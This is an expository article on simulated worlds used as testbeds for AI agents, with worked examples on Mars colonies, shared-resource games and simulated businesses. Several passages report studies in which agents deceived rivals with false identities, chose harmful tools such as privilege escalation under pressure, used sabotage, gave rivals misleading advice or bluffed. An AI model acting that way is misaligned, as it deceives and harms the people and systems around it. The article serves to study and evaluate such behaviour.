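# Simulated Worlds as Testbeds for AI Agents, from Mars Colonies to Rival Businesses

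## What these testbeds are and where they came from

In AI research, a simulated world is a computer program that represents a place, such as a Mars base, a market or a town, and lets one or more AI systems act in it over many steps. Researchers use these worlds to study how AI systems plan, trade, cooperate, compete and fail. Most of the systems are now language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the method is older than language models.

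Port of Mars is a good example of how these testbeds work because its rules fit on a page. It began as a game in which five human players maintain a settlement on Mars. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) replaced all five with a language model. In a round, the program sends the model playing the Politician the rules, the Politician's points so far, a short description of a personality, the state of the port and a summary of the planning meeting that the five players have just held. If the port's health, which starts at 100, is at 60, the program draws two event cards, perhaps a dust storm and a crop failure. It draws one card when health is above 65 and three when it is below 35.

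The Politician has ten coins, which expire at the end of the round. One coin buys one point of port health. Two coins buy a Governance card and three buy a Culture or a Legacy card, but coins can't buy Science or Finance cards, so the Politician has to trade for those. Sets of cards buy accomplishments, which earn points. The model replies with a brief explanation and a number between two tags, for instance 4 coins for health. The program reads the number, does the same for the other four players, processes purchases and trades, and updates the totals. If the five players put in 20 coins in total, health rises from 60 to 80. The next round opens with a fixed deduction of 25 for wear and tear, which leaves 55. If health reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins. If the port lasts nine rounds (the players do not know the number), the player with the most points wins.

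The players share 50 coins a round, and wear takes 25 points off the port. Leaving events aside, the port holds steady only if players give up half their budget on average. A player who pays nothing while the others pay breathes the same air and ends up with more cards. If nobody pays, a port at 60 fails in three rounds. Economists call this a *social dilemma*, in which each player gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does so.

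The *agent* in this game is the language model, which observes the world, chooses an action and receives the result at each step. Other learned policies can also serve as the agent. The *simulator* is the program that stores the state of the world and computes how each action changes it. In this game, it handles the health counter, the deck, the prices and the deduction. A *run* is one complete playthrough, from the world's starting state to its end.

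The *scaffold* is the software between the model and the simulator, including the model's prompt, memory, tools and turn order. It is easy to overlook, but it can decide the result. When Slumbers and colleagues gave the players the full history of the game, the players performed badly and forgot rules. Without the full history, they bought cards that did not fit the goal they had pursued in the previous round. The researchers fixed this by carrying forward a summary of the last round and two written plans, one for health spending and one for the next accomplishment. The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash throughout, so anyone who had seen only the early games could have blamed the model for a fault in the scaffold. The scaffold also has a single call to the model write all five voices in the planning meeting, which is closer to one author writing dialogue than to five parties negotiating.

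A *competitive world* ranks agents against each other, or makes one agent's gain largely another's loss. In a *constructive world*, the agents must build or maintain something, such as a base, a food supply or a set of laws. Port of Mars is both, because it ranks players by points and they must maintain the port.

### Three things called a Mars colony simulator

The phrase "Mars colony simulator" covers models of human settlers, simulations of a base staffed by AI agents, and contests between colonies run by rival agents. Readers who confuse them will draw wrong conclusions, most often from the settler models, because those have received the most press coverage.

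The usual example is a model from George Mason University in Virginia. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) uses it to estimate how few people could keep a mining colony going. The colony is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and each step of the program represents one week. Each settler has a health value, two skills (management and engineering) that add up to 100, and one of four personality types: agreeable, social, reactive or neurotic. The type sets the settler's starting score for coping with stress, from 0.98 for agreeable to 0.84 for neurotic.

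Every week each settler turns in a random direction, moves one cell and sleeps, which restores some health. Settlers who come near each other may interact, which raises or lowers their health and coping depending on their types. Pairs whose combined skills reach a threshold then produce food, water and air. A settler who cannot get the weekly ration loses health and dies when it reaches zero. Every 78 weeks a supply ship is due, though it may fail to arrive, and up to four new settlers may join. Accidents happen at random, and each one halves one of the colony's stocks.

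The team ran the model for 28 simulated years with starting populations from 10 to 170. They called a colony stable if it kept at least ten people, or got back to ten within a year and a half. The smallest starting population that met this standard was 22, the figure the press reported. Agreeable settlers lasted longest, and neurotic ones were the most likely to die.

The minimum starting population of 22 is less certain than it sounds. In the paper's table, colonies that start with 22, 30 or 34 people pass, but those that start with 26 or 38 fail, which would not happen if 22 were a true minimum. The team did only five runs, and accidents and deaths were random, so luck could account for much of the pattern below 42. Newcomers also matter, because 28 years allow about 18 supply dates and a fortunate colony could take in some 70 extra people. The paper is also inconsistent about where supplies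 come from. Its list of assumptions includes local production of food, air and water, but according to the results section, the team assumed no local production and let the colony live on stores and shipments.

*An Agent-Based Model of Space Settlements*, the model's entry in a public code library, presents the finding that a settlement needs tens of people, not hundreds, as a correction to earlier work. Felton (2023), in *Mars Simulation Finds One Personality Type Should Probably Not Colonize*, cites an earlier figure of 110 from a 2020 study and notes that the George Mason colony gets regular supplies from Earth, which probably explains much of the gap. The personality result is nearly built into the model, because neurotic settlers start with the lowest coping score, benefit least from company, and receive the largest penalty when their coping runs low. Arguello and colleagues concede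 that they cannot validate the model, since there is no Mars colony to compare it with, and they offer it mainly as a way to find problems worth thinking about.

We can't learn anything about AI agents from this model, whatever its value for human crews. The settlers receive no instructions and choose no actions. They walk at random, the program picks their partners, and the paper notes that they have no explicit adaptation. The program therefore has no place where a better or worse AI model would make a difference. The numbers that drive the outcome are guesses about human temperament under stress, so we can't infer from them how many AI agents a base would need or whether agreeable agents would keep it running longer.

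*Lunar base agent-based modeling* (Vera, Berea and Kennedy, 2026) continues this kind of work. Like the Mars model, it studies a human crew, simulating astronauts who have skills, emotional states and personality traits at a Moon base. It accounts for chance more carefully, using tens of thousands of iterations where the Mars model had five runs.

In simulations of base operations, AI agents do the work. *Agent Mars* (Wang, 2026) describes a base with 93 roles. In Mars Barn, a single developer's open-source project, an AI "governor" allocates power each day, according to *Mars Barn Master Plan* (kody-w, 2026). An agent's decisions can save or lose such a base if the simulator calculates their consequences.

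Contests between colonies are much rarer. *Four Colonies Enter* (kody-w, 2026) comes closest, with a race between four colonies under the same physics. A colony high on Olympus Mons with the largest area of solar panels took an early lead, one at Jezero Crater struggled but survived, and two in a deep basin and a canyon failed. But the colonies differ only in site and settings, and the post names no AI models in charge of them, so the race compares configurations. No published study seems to have given rival AI models a Mars colony each. Evidence on how agents behave as rivals has to come from simulated businesses and games.

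### From fixed rules to language models

The George Mason model belongs to a tradition called agent-based modelling, which uses the word "agent" more loosely, for any simulated individual, however simple. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) divides such models into agents, an environment and the interactions between them. The modeller specifies the individuals and observes how they behave as a group. Early versions ran on fixed rules. Others used equations. In one well-known model of pedestrians, a force pulls each walker towards a destination while other forces push the walker away from obstacles and other people. Later modellers added chance, and then machine learning. In Gao and colleagues' view, these agents were limited because most only reacted to what they sensed, and one made for a financial market could be useless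 anywhere else.

Reinforcement learning removed the need to write every rule by hand. A program tries actions in a game, receives a reward for some of them, and shifts towards those that bring more reward. By 2017 Leibo, one of the three researchers behind the Port of Mars study, and others were studying reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemmas, including one over a common resource. A 2022 paper reported that such agents had learned to barter. Wang credits this work with policies that scale and agents that learn to communicate, but finds the results narrow, tied to fixed interfaces and lacking the flexibility of language.

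Language models changed how researchers set an agent's goal. Slumbers and colleagues observe that a language model has no natural counterpart to the reward in reinforcement learning, so offering it rewards makes little sense. Researchers instead describe a role and a goal in words. This makes a new world quick to set up, but changing the wording can change the behaviour under study.

Smallville, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, drew attention to the approach. It is a small sandbox town whose inhabitants run on a language model with a long-term memory and a way to reflect on it. According to Wang's summary, that was enough for dozens of characters to behave believably and coordinate with each other. The aim was to make the characters come across as people, not to test whether an agent can run anything. Project Sid followed in 2024 and put a community of agents into Minecraft, the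 block-building game. In *SimWorld* (2025), Ren, Zhuang and colleagues class both as scripted, small-scale communities that are too closed for richer social behaviour, though they were presenting a larger simulator of their own and had a reason to judge earlier ones harshly.

That simulator, SimWorld, is a three-dimensional city. In its test case, agents bid for delivery orders and invest in equipment. The two models with the highest profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, also behaved erratically. Some agents spent all their money on scooters they never used.

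Since then, the simulations have become longer. In CEO-Bench, which The Decoder covered in *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Most current models went broke, and a simple set of rules without AI beat nearly all of them.

Researchers have also begun to put different models into the same world, creating a *mixed population*. Port of Mars has a *homogeneous* population, with the same model in every seat. In the Stanford project *Agent Island*, models compete in games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. Emergence World ran several societies on different models, including one with a mixed population, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*.

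### Why researchers simulate at all

Researchers use simulated worlds partly because many events of interest are rare, harmful or both. Wang argues that nobody can test the operation of a whole Mars base on real hardware, which leaves simulation as the main tool. Simulation also lets developers test agents on more ordinary trouble without risking real money. Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business from Andon Labs, includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late deliveries, and trusted firms that go out of business. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and in one case paid before it had an order specification.

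A simulator can also record every observation, message and action, so when a colony collapses in week 40, a researcher can go back to the decision in week 12 that caused it. In a real organisation, much of this information is never recorded. However, an agent's explanation of a decision is also text generated by the model, and it may not be the actual reason for the decision.

Researchers can also restart a simulated world with one thing changed, as Slumbers and colleagues did when they compared games in which the players could talk with games in which they could not. Most simulators generate random events from a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence, so every agent can face the same storm on the same day. Kody-w proposes to run Mars Barn with 10,000 different seeds and to call a design robust if at least 99% of the bases survive 365 Martian days. Two runs with the same seed can still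 differ, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness that the simulator's seed does not control.

The remaining reasons concern the weaknesses of fixed sets of test questions. *Agent Island* names two familiar ones: saturation, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them, and contamination, when the questions or answers are in the training data. A game against rivals who adapt has no answer key to memorise and no top score, though its ranking shows only who beat whom, not whether any of them played well. Contamination can affect simulations too. Slumbers and colleagues chose Port of Mars partly because little had been written about it, so the model was less likely to be repeating published strategies.

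Short tasks also leave out the long series of decisions involved in running a company, each made under uncertainty and each limiting the next. The Princeton researchers who built CEO-Bench point out, as The Decoder reports, that the tasks agents now do well on tend to have a clear goal, a few actions and quick feedback. In a 500-day run, an early mistake has time to grow, though the agent also has time to notice it.

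A question set tests a model alone, so it can't show how the model behaves with other agents. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on how agents behave, collects studies in which several agents share scarce resources or have opposed goals, and finds conflict, changes of strategy and manipulation. In one study, agents claimed false identities and made up stories to get rivals eliminated.

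## Setting the question and the incentives

An agent that makes up a story to get a rival eliminated has shown that it can deceive, but not that it tends to, because the game may have left it no other way to survive. If agents start lying only after they have seen another agent profit from a lie, the behaviour is a property of the group. Researchers have to choose whether to study ability, tendency or group behaviour before they build a world, because a world that suits one question can be useless for the others.

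An agent's *capability* is what it can do. A world that measures capability needs a clear goal, a score that skill can raise, and enough difficulty to separate good agents from poor ones. CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a software company for 500 days, fits that description. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) writes the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), a formula from educational testing in which more ability always raises that chance. Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and σ converts any number into a probability.

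*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a *propensity* as what an agent tends to do. A stronger propensity is not always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so an agent can miss the best option by being too cautious or too reckless. Their formula for propensities therefore multiplies two curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product. θ is now the strength of the tendency, and the agent is likely to succeed only if θ is between the lower limit l and the upper limit u.

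A world for measuring propensity should be easy, because in a hard one an agent may end up on the harmful course for lack of skill. It should also offer several courses that work. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this by giving a model two tools for the same task, one safe and one harmful, and putting it under pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases under pressure. But the simulator returns an error for every valid call to the safe tool, so the score measures how long a model persists with a safe tool that keeps failing, which is narrower than a preference between two working tools.

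Questions about groups need a world in which each agent's actions change what the others face. Designers also need to assign roles sparingly, because if they appoint a leader, they can't claim that leadership emerged from the simulation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift from asking how agents perform in a given structure to asking what structure emerges from their interactions.

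Group size should vary too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for simple games and turn them into short programs, which then played in groups of 4 to 256. In a game about a shared resource, the strategies that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote for the good of the group did well in groups of 4. But in groups of 64 made up entirely of such strategies, welfare reached only half of the possible range, which no test of a single agent would have revealed.

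### The formal model

The standard model for all these worlds is the *partially observable stochastic game*. As *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) defines it, the game has these parts:

- players i = 1, …, n
- a set of states S, and a distribution b₀ that gives the probability of each starting state
- for each player, a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of possible observations Oᵢ
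- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take the joint action a
- an observation rule Zᵢ(oᵢ | s, a, s′), the probability that player i then observes oᵢ
- a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player
- a number of steps D, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less

Each player tries to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) over the D steps.

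In a world of four colonies, the players are the agents that run them. The state is everything the simulator stores, such as oxygen, crops, batteries and weather. An action might be to move power from the greenhouse to the heaters. The joint action is the list of what all four colonies did this month. The transition rule uses the whole list to determine the next state, so one colony's harvest affects the others. An observation is the part of the state that an agent can see, perhaps only its own gauges. The reward is whatever counts as doing well.

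The designer controls all of these parts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the environment determines whether an observation includes the other agents' actions, and that a game in which all agents share one reward can represent only cooperation. When rewards differ, the best course for one player depends on what the others do, so there may be no best solution to compare the agents with.

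A language model agent knows about its reward only through its prompt, and that description can differ from the reward in the researcher's code. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this fault in one of their own games. According to a message shown to the players, both would get a point if one correctly predicted the other's confidence, but the code gave the point only to the player who made the prediction.

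### An illustration: four colonies and an algae tank

In this invented example, four colonies share a tank that holds 100 units of algae. Each month they harvest some, and what is left doubles, up to 100 units. If each colony takes 12.5 units from a full tank, 50 remain and the tank is full again the next month. The structure resembles that of GovSim, which tests how sustainably language models use a common resource.

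Now one colony takes 25 units a month and the others continue as before. In the third month, total demand is 62.5 units but the tank holds only 25, so the simulator divides the 25 units among the colonies in proportion to their demand.

| Month | Tank at start | Greedy colony's total | Each neighbour's total | Each colony's total if all take 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
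| 2 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 60 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 62.5 |

Greed benefits a colony only in runs of four months or fewer. In longer runs, the greedy colony would have done better to take its 12.5 like everyone else. A researcher who stops the run at month 4 has therefore built a social dilemma, but in a 12-month run steady greed is a mistake, at least while the neighbours do not react.

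Whether the colonies know when the run will end matters as much. Suppose they know it lasts 12 months, and each can take either 12.5 or 25 units a month. Algae left over at the end is worthless, so everyone takes 25 in month 12. In month 11, a colony that takes an extra 12.5 units leaves 12.5 fewer to double, so the tank holds 25 fewer in month 12. The colony's quarter of that loss is only 6.25, so it takes the extra. The same reasoning applies to month 10 and every month before it. Colonies that reason this way empty the tank in month 1 and get 25 units each, instead of the 150 they would have got by taking 12.5 every month.

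This reasoning is called *backward induction*. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short proof that refusing to help is the only equilibrium at every step of a game if the end is fixed and known, and if helping lowers the helper's payoff while refusing leaves it unchanged.

The argument can fail if the ending is uncertain. If the run continues after each month with probability p and the neighbours never react, a restrained colony can expect 12.5/(1 − p) units and a greedy one 25 + 25p + 10p². These totals are about equal at p = 0.75. At p = 0.9 restraint brings 125 units and greed about 56, while at p = 0.5 greed brings 40 and restraint 25.

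The final month also needs careful scoring. In the resource game that Willis and colleagues used, total welfare is highest when everyone holds back until the last round and then takes everything. An agent that takes all it can in a known final round may be doing what is best for the group, so a designer who counts this as greed may misjudge the agent.

### What language models do when they know the end

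Real agents need not reason as the theory assumes. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through repeated games. In one game, two players choose between the letters J and F. If both choose J, they get 3 points each, and if both choose F, they get 1 point each. If they choose differently, the player who chose F gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. The prompt states that there are ten rounds.

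Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated. People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, but concedes that they may just not have applied backward induction.

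The less flattering reading has some support, though from a smaller model. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the prompt gave a probability of continuing than when it gave a fixed length for the game. But in an announced final round it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, so it was apparently not working backwards from the end.

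Models also respond differently to changes in the chance that a game will end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised that chance from 10% to 25% and then to 75% per round. Gemini became less forgiving and always defected at 75%. OpenAI's model became more forgiving between 10% and 25%, though in theory it should have become less forgiving.

Cooperation is harder to interpret when players don't know how long a game will last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran a similar game for 15 rounds, and their models kept cooperating about nine times in ten until the end. They first compared this with backward induction, which made the cooperation look irrational. They withdrew the comparison because the prompt had shown the current round number but not the total, and in theory, cooperation can be rational when players don't know when a game will end. Port of Mars also hides its number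 of rounds, so the same caution applies to cooperation there.

The obvious remedy is to run both versions, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does. It specifies a probability of continuing in its "Dice" sessions and a number of rounds in its "Finite" sessions.

### The goal and the score

A single sentence in the prompt can trigger a behaviour. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world in which five small models use energy for every word fragment they generate, and the larger ones use more. They earn energy by answering exam questions, presented as jobs, and shut down when they run out. Each agent was told to maximise its own energy in one version and the total energy of all agents in the other.

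Agents with the selfish goal never donated energy. With the collective goal, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations and three others between 3% and 13%, mostly to revive the two largest models. Those two earned less than half of what they spent, so the donors probably reduced the total they were supposed to maximise. They seem to have responded to the idea of helping without calculating whether their donations would increase that total.

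However, the collective goal led to donations only when agents could run out of energy. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agents shut down or donated under either goal. The wording still affected other choices. Under the collective goal, the largest model turned to easier jobs and earned 1.03 units of energy for each unit spent instead of 1.51. Each setting had five runs, enough to see a behaviour appear but few for estimating its size.

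Scoring can have an equally large effect. In the algae tank, if a colony's score is the amount it harvests, greed stops being the best strategy after four months. If the colony with the most algae wins, greed is the better strategy in a run of any length, because the greedy colony always finishes ahead of its neighbours. After five months, its 60 units are less than the 62.5 it could have had, but more than a neighbour's 30. In a winner-take-all contest, an agent can also gain by damaging a rival, even if it earns nothing directly. This matters in ranked worlds such as Vending-Bench Arena.

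Port of Mars softens this with a rule that nobody wins if the port fails. A similar rule that nobody wins if the tank is empty at the end would make constant greed useless in any run of three months or more.

### Communication and punishment

Most designers expect communication to help. When they test this by removing it, they need to check what else changes. In the Energy Society, agents who choose the same job split the reward. Without a discussion phase, the number of times agents chose the same job rose from about 13 to 21 per run under the selfish goal and from 9 to 21 under the collective one. Hansen and colleagues take this as proof that discussion is vital to coordination.

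Their other results weaken that claim. Discussion uses energy, so agents who could not talk survived longer and attempted more jobs, which by itself produces more collisions. In the version without the extra energy deduction for size, all five agents stayed active and could talk, and they still collided 19 or 20 times per run. Part of the rise, perhaps most of it, came from having more agents alive. A fairer test would deduct the same energy from the silent agents or count collisions per attempt.

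Punishment changes the incentives directly. If the other three colonies respond to the first greedy month by taking 25 each, the tank is empty after the second month and the greedy colony ends with 43.75 units instead of 60. Greed is then the better choice only in runs of three months or fewer. A fine of more than 25 units would remove the gain from constant greed in runs of any length. But if the simulator imposes the fine automatically, the runs can't show whether agents would enforce a rule themselves. If an agent must give up units to fine another, each will prefer that someone else do it, which adds a second dilemma.

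Punishment also depends on what agents can see. Colonists who see only the tank level know that somebody took too much, but not who. Willis and colleagues deliberately chose such a world. Their players were anonymous, could not talk, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They then simulated users who copy whichever model and attitude earns more. Depending on the game, welfare ended at 57% to 91% of the possible range in groups of 4 and at 4% to 23% in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations need reputations, communication channels or limits on what agents may do. They did not test whether these remedies work, so their runs support only a warning about large groups without them.

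### The list of actions

An agent in a simulator can do only what the program allows. If the program has no action for poisoning the tank, no colony will poison it, and the clean record gives no information about the agents. But if the prompt lists a tool for poisoning, the designer has told the agents that poisoning is possible and perhaps expected.

Hansen and colleagues added an action called sabotage, which for a small price made a job worthless to everyone who attempted it. Only one of the five agents used it, four times, and only under the selfish goal. The agents may have avoided it out of decency, because it was plainly labeled, or because it earned the saboteur nothing. Emergence World also gave its agents harmful tools, so its crime figures are hard to interpret for the same reason.

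Labels can change how often a model chooses a harmful tool. Sehwag and colleagues gave harmful tools innocent names without changing what the tools did or the warnings about their consequences. One name, for example, changed from forcing "privilege escalation" to enabling "direct log access". OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tools 15.8% of the time under the original names and 59.3% under the new ones. A low rate of harm under an alarming label may therefore show little more than the model's reaction to the label. Affonso avoids part of this problem by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters.

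Another approach is to watch for harm done through ordinary actions. In the Energy Society's discussions, agents could recommend the same job to several others while choosing a different one for themselves, and they did this more often under the selfish goal. They gave this advice without any label suggesting it, though it is not always hostile, since two agents may both have a good chance at a valuable job.

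The designer also has to decide what happens when an agent gives no valid answer. In the study by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, a limit on reply length caused some models to return blanks, which the software replaced with fixed moves. The researchers had to discard their profile of one model, Kimi K2, because some of the recorded choices came from the software.

### Does the designer get what the prompt asks for?

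One objection to such studies is that they only return the designer's instructions in another form. *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, by Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues, is a good example. Its agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, build industry and armies while sharing a finite biosphere. Some prompts prescribe a strategy. Under the "killer" strategy, agents are to build as much military power as possible and attack weaker neighbours. Under the "green" strategy, they are to produce clean industry and restore the biosphere.

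When every agent was green, several survived to the end in all 50 runs. Bertolotti and colleagues call this far from trivial because green agents could still attack, but it is close to what the prompt requested. In worlds that mixed killers with greens, a single agent sometimes eliminated all the others. When the prompt prescribed no strategy, several agents survived in about 39% of runs and the biosphere collapsed in the rest. No agent conquered the others in any of these runs.

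The runs without a strategy are more informative about the model, but the objection still partly applies to them. The rules and the goal are still in the prompt, and Bertolotti and colleagues concede that GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included similar dilemmas.

Researchers usually deal with the effects of prompt wording by varying the prompt and reporting the range of results. Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude, including "altruistic" and "prosocial" for one and "selfish" and "opportunistic" for the other, and collected equal numbers of strategies from each. Words with similar meanings generally produced similar strategies, with the one exception of "collective" in the resource game, so their main contrast does not depend on the choice of a single word.

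Romero-Alvarado and colleagues go further and measure the effect of the prompt itself. They prompt a model towards one extreme of a tendency, then towards the other, and estimate how far its behaviour shifts. Estimates from one set of tasks helped predict behaviour on tasks they had held back, which suggests the prompts produced more than noise.

Comparing models under the same prompt also answers part of the objection. Affonso's models received the same rules, yet their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and the prompt alone can't explain that spread. But one prompt is not enough to rank models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured how often models bluffed in a game of claims and challenges. Under the original framing, Claude Haiku's bluffing rate was about 0.59 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.08. When they reframed the prompt, Claude Haiku's rate stayed about the same, while GPT-4o-mini's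 rose to between 0.65 and 0.67. Testing only one framing would have given a clear ranking of the two models, but the other framing reversed it.

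## Building a Mars base or colony simulator

The prompt sets an agent's goal, and the simulator determines the results of its choices. A simulator needs a world state, rules for changing it, roles for the agents, channels for their messages, memory and a score. Two projects from February 2026 have almost opposite emphases. Agent Mars, Wang's framework for studying how a base operates, has an elaborate organisation with a chain of command, deputies and votes. Mars Barn, by kody-w, calculates heat, sunlight and accidents.

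The evidence on Mars Barn is informal and sometimes contradictory. It comes from the developer's posts and the project's README, the file that introduces the code. *Simulating Mars in 200 Lines of Python With No Dependencies* (kody-w, 2026) reports that the first version kept the habitat at about 19°C and passed all ten of its checks against NASA data. But the README, *Mars Barn* (kody-w, 2026), describes an earlier state of the program in which the interior fell to −65°C. The project is still a useful example because its rules are simple enough to check by hand.

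### World state and physical rules

In Mars Barn, the world state includes the habitat's temperature, energy reserve, solar panel efficiency and food supply, as well as the health of a crew of four. Each step lasts one *sol*, a Martian day of 24 hours and 37 minutes. *The Rappter Playbook*, kody-w's guide to a related game called Mars Barn Opus, advises builders to store the change at each step as well as the new value. A reading of 15°C is hard to interpret alone, but if the previous reading was 25°C, the heating is failing.

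The physical rules calculate the next state from the current one. For heat, the figures in the Mars Barn README match two textbook formulas:

- heat lost by conduction = A(T_in − T_out)/R
- heat lost by radiation = εσA(T_in⁴ − T_out⁴)

Here A is the outer surface area of the habitat (200 square metres), R is the resistance of its insulation (12) and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). The emissivity ε ranges from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfectly black surface. With 293 kelvin (20°C) inside and 210 kelvin outside, conduction removes 1.4 kilowatts. At an emissivity of 0.9, radiation removes another 55.4 kilowatts, but the heater supplies only 8 kilowatts. kody-w attributes the frozen interior to the surface. Real designs use reflective coatings, and an emissivity of 0.05 reduces the radiation to 3.1 kilowatts, which the heater can replace.

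This repair probably hides the real fault. The radiation figures come out exactly right only if the habitat's outer skin is as warm as the room. But heat has to cross the insulation before the skin can radiate it, and this insulation lets through only about 1.4 kilowatts, not the 55 kilowatts the model had been losing. The skin would therefore stay close to the outdoor temperature, and the coating would hardly matter.

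The project's tests did not catch this. *Eight Modules, Eight Agents* (kody-w, 2026) describes tests of physical plausibility, such as whether surface air pressure is between 400 and 900 pascals and falls with altitude. These tests are useful, as is the project's practice of standardizing units (kelvin, pascals, watts per square metre) so that separately written modules fit together. But a test that only checks whether a result is in a sensible range will pass a wrong formula if another number offsets the error.

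The solar module uses the planet's position in its orbit, the dust in the air and any storms to calculate how much light reaches the panels. Another module generates random events. *How We Made a Mars Colony That Refuses to Die* (kody-w, 2026) describes the project's forecasting tool, in which a large meteorite strikes once every 500 sols on average and a global dust storm arrives once every 2,000. The storm cuts solar power to 15%. The tool simulates 20 possible futures, and kody-w reports that the colony survived the first 100 sols in all of them. Those futures add up to 2,000 sols, so there is a 37% chance that none contained a global storm.

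Event rules can also introduce effects that have no physical basis. In Mars Barn Opus, a risk index rises when supplies are short, morale is low or crew members have died, and at its maximum it triples the chance of an accident. The rule covers micrometeorites, so they hit a colony more often when it is short of supplies. This may make a better game, but in a study it would exaggerate the effect of early mistakes.

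Agent Mars has no physical rules of this kind. Each of its 13 scenarios is a paragraph of text that describes a situation, some constraints and the documents the agents must produce. The scenarios are:

- daily operations
- an emergency with several simultaneous alarms
- a scientific expedition
- a plant disease in the greenhouse
- a spacewalk through a radio shadow
- a fall in oxygen production
- a suspected cyberattack
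- a dust storm
- a leak in the habitat
- an outbreak of disease among the crew
- a stuck rover
- a shortage of material for the 3D printer
- two spacecraft that request overlapping landing slots

In the leak scenario, the pressure in one ring of the habitat is falling by 0.2 kilopascals a minute. In a physical simulator, the ring would lose 6 kilopascals in half an hour unless somebody patched the hole. In Agent Mars, the figure is only text in the prompt. The agents write a plan for isolating the ring and a procedure for patching it, but the program doesn't calculate whether these would have stopped the leak. Wang lists the missing physics among the limitations and suggests connecting the framework to detailed models of power, heat, air and water.

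Agent Mars tracks only organisational state: who is online, who controls each machine, which messages the agents have sent and what they remember. It can therefore help researchers study how a team produces a plan, but it can't show whether the plan would keep anyone alive.

### Roles and the control of machines

A role in Agent Mars is a language model with a job title. Of the 93 agents, 71 play humans and 22 act as controllers for machines, which Wang calls assets. They form seven layers:

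| Layer | Agents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and Governance | 4 | commander, safety and ethics officer |
| Mission Operations | 16 | spacewalk lead, network engineer |
| Civics and Wellbeing | 11 | trauma surgeon, morale officer |
| Infrastructure | 25 | water engineer, reactor engineer |
| Science and Exploration | 10 | astrobiologist, laboratory manager |
| Data and AI | 5 | mapping engineer |
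| Assets | 22 | rovers, airlock, greenhouse, reactor |

Most of these agents send no messages in any given run. Daily operations, the busiest scenario, takes about 43 messages, so even if each came from a different agent, more than half of the roster would send nothing. The disease outbreak scenario takes only three messages. Results from Agent Mars are therefore about small and medium-sized groups drawn from a large roster.

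Each machine has two human roles assigned to it, a primary controller and a backup. If the primary is offline, the backup takes over, and if both are offline, nobody controls the machine. Suppose each person is offline with probability p, independently of everyone else. Then the backup controls a given machine with probability p(1 − p), and nobody controls it with probability p². With 22 machines and p = 0.1, we expect backups to control 22 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.98 machines and 22 × 0.01 = 0.22 machines to have no controller.

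The roster does not fit the assumption that machines lose their controllers independently. A single monitoring engineer is the primary controller of all three habitat units, which handle air and water circulation, cabin pressure and alarms. This leaves the expected numbers unchanged, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked, but it makes it much more likely that all three units lose their controllers at once. The chance that all three primary controllers are offline together is one in ten, compared with one in 1,000 if three different engineers ran the units. Although the three backups are different people, the chance that all three units have no controller still rises from one in a million to one in 10,000.

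The averages are wrong if a primary and a backup are offline for the same reason. Wang names illness, spacewalks and communications blackouts as causes of absence, and a blackout or an infection could easily affect both people. In the extreme case, where the backup is always missing when the primary is, the expected number of machines without a controller is 2.2 instead of 0.22. A builder who wants to test resilience should simulate specific causes of absence, so that one cause can remove several people at once.

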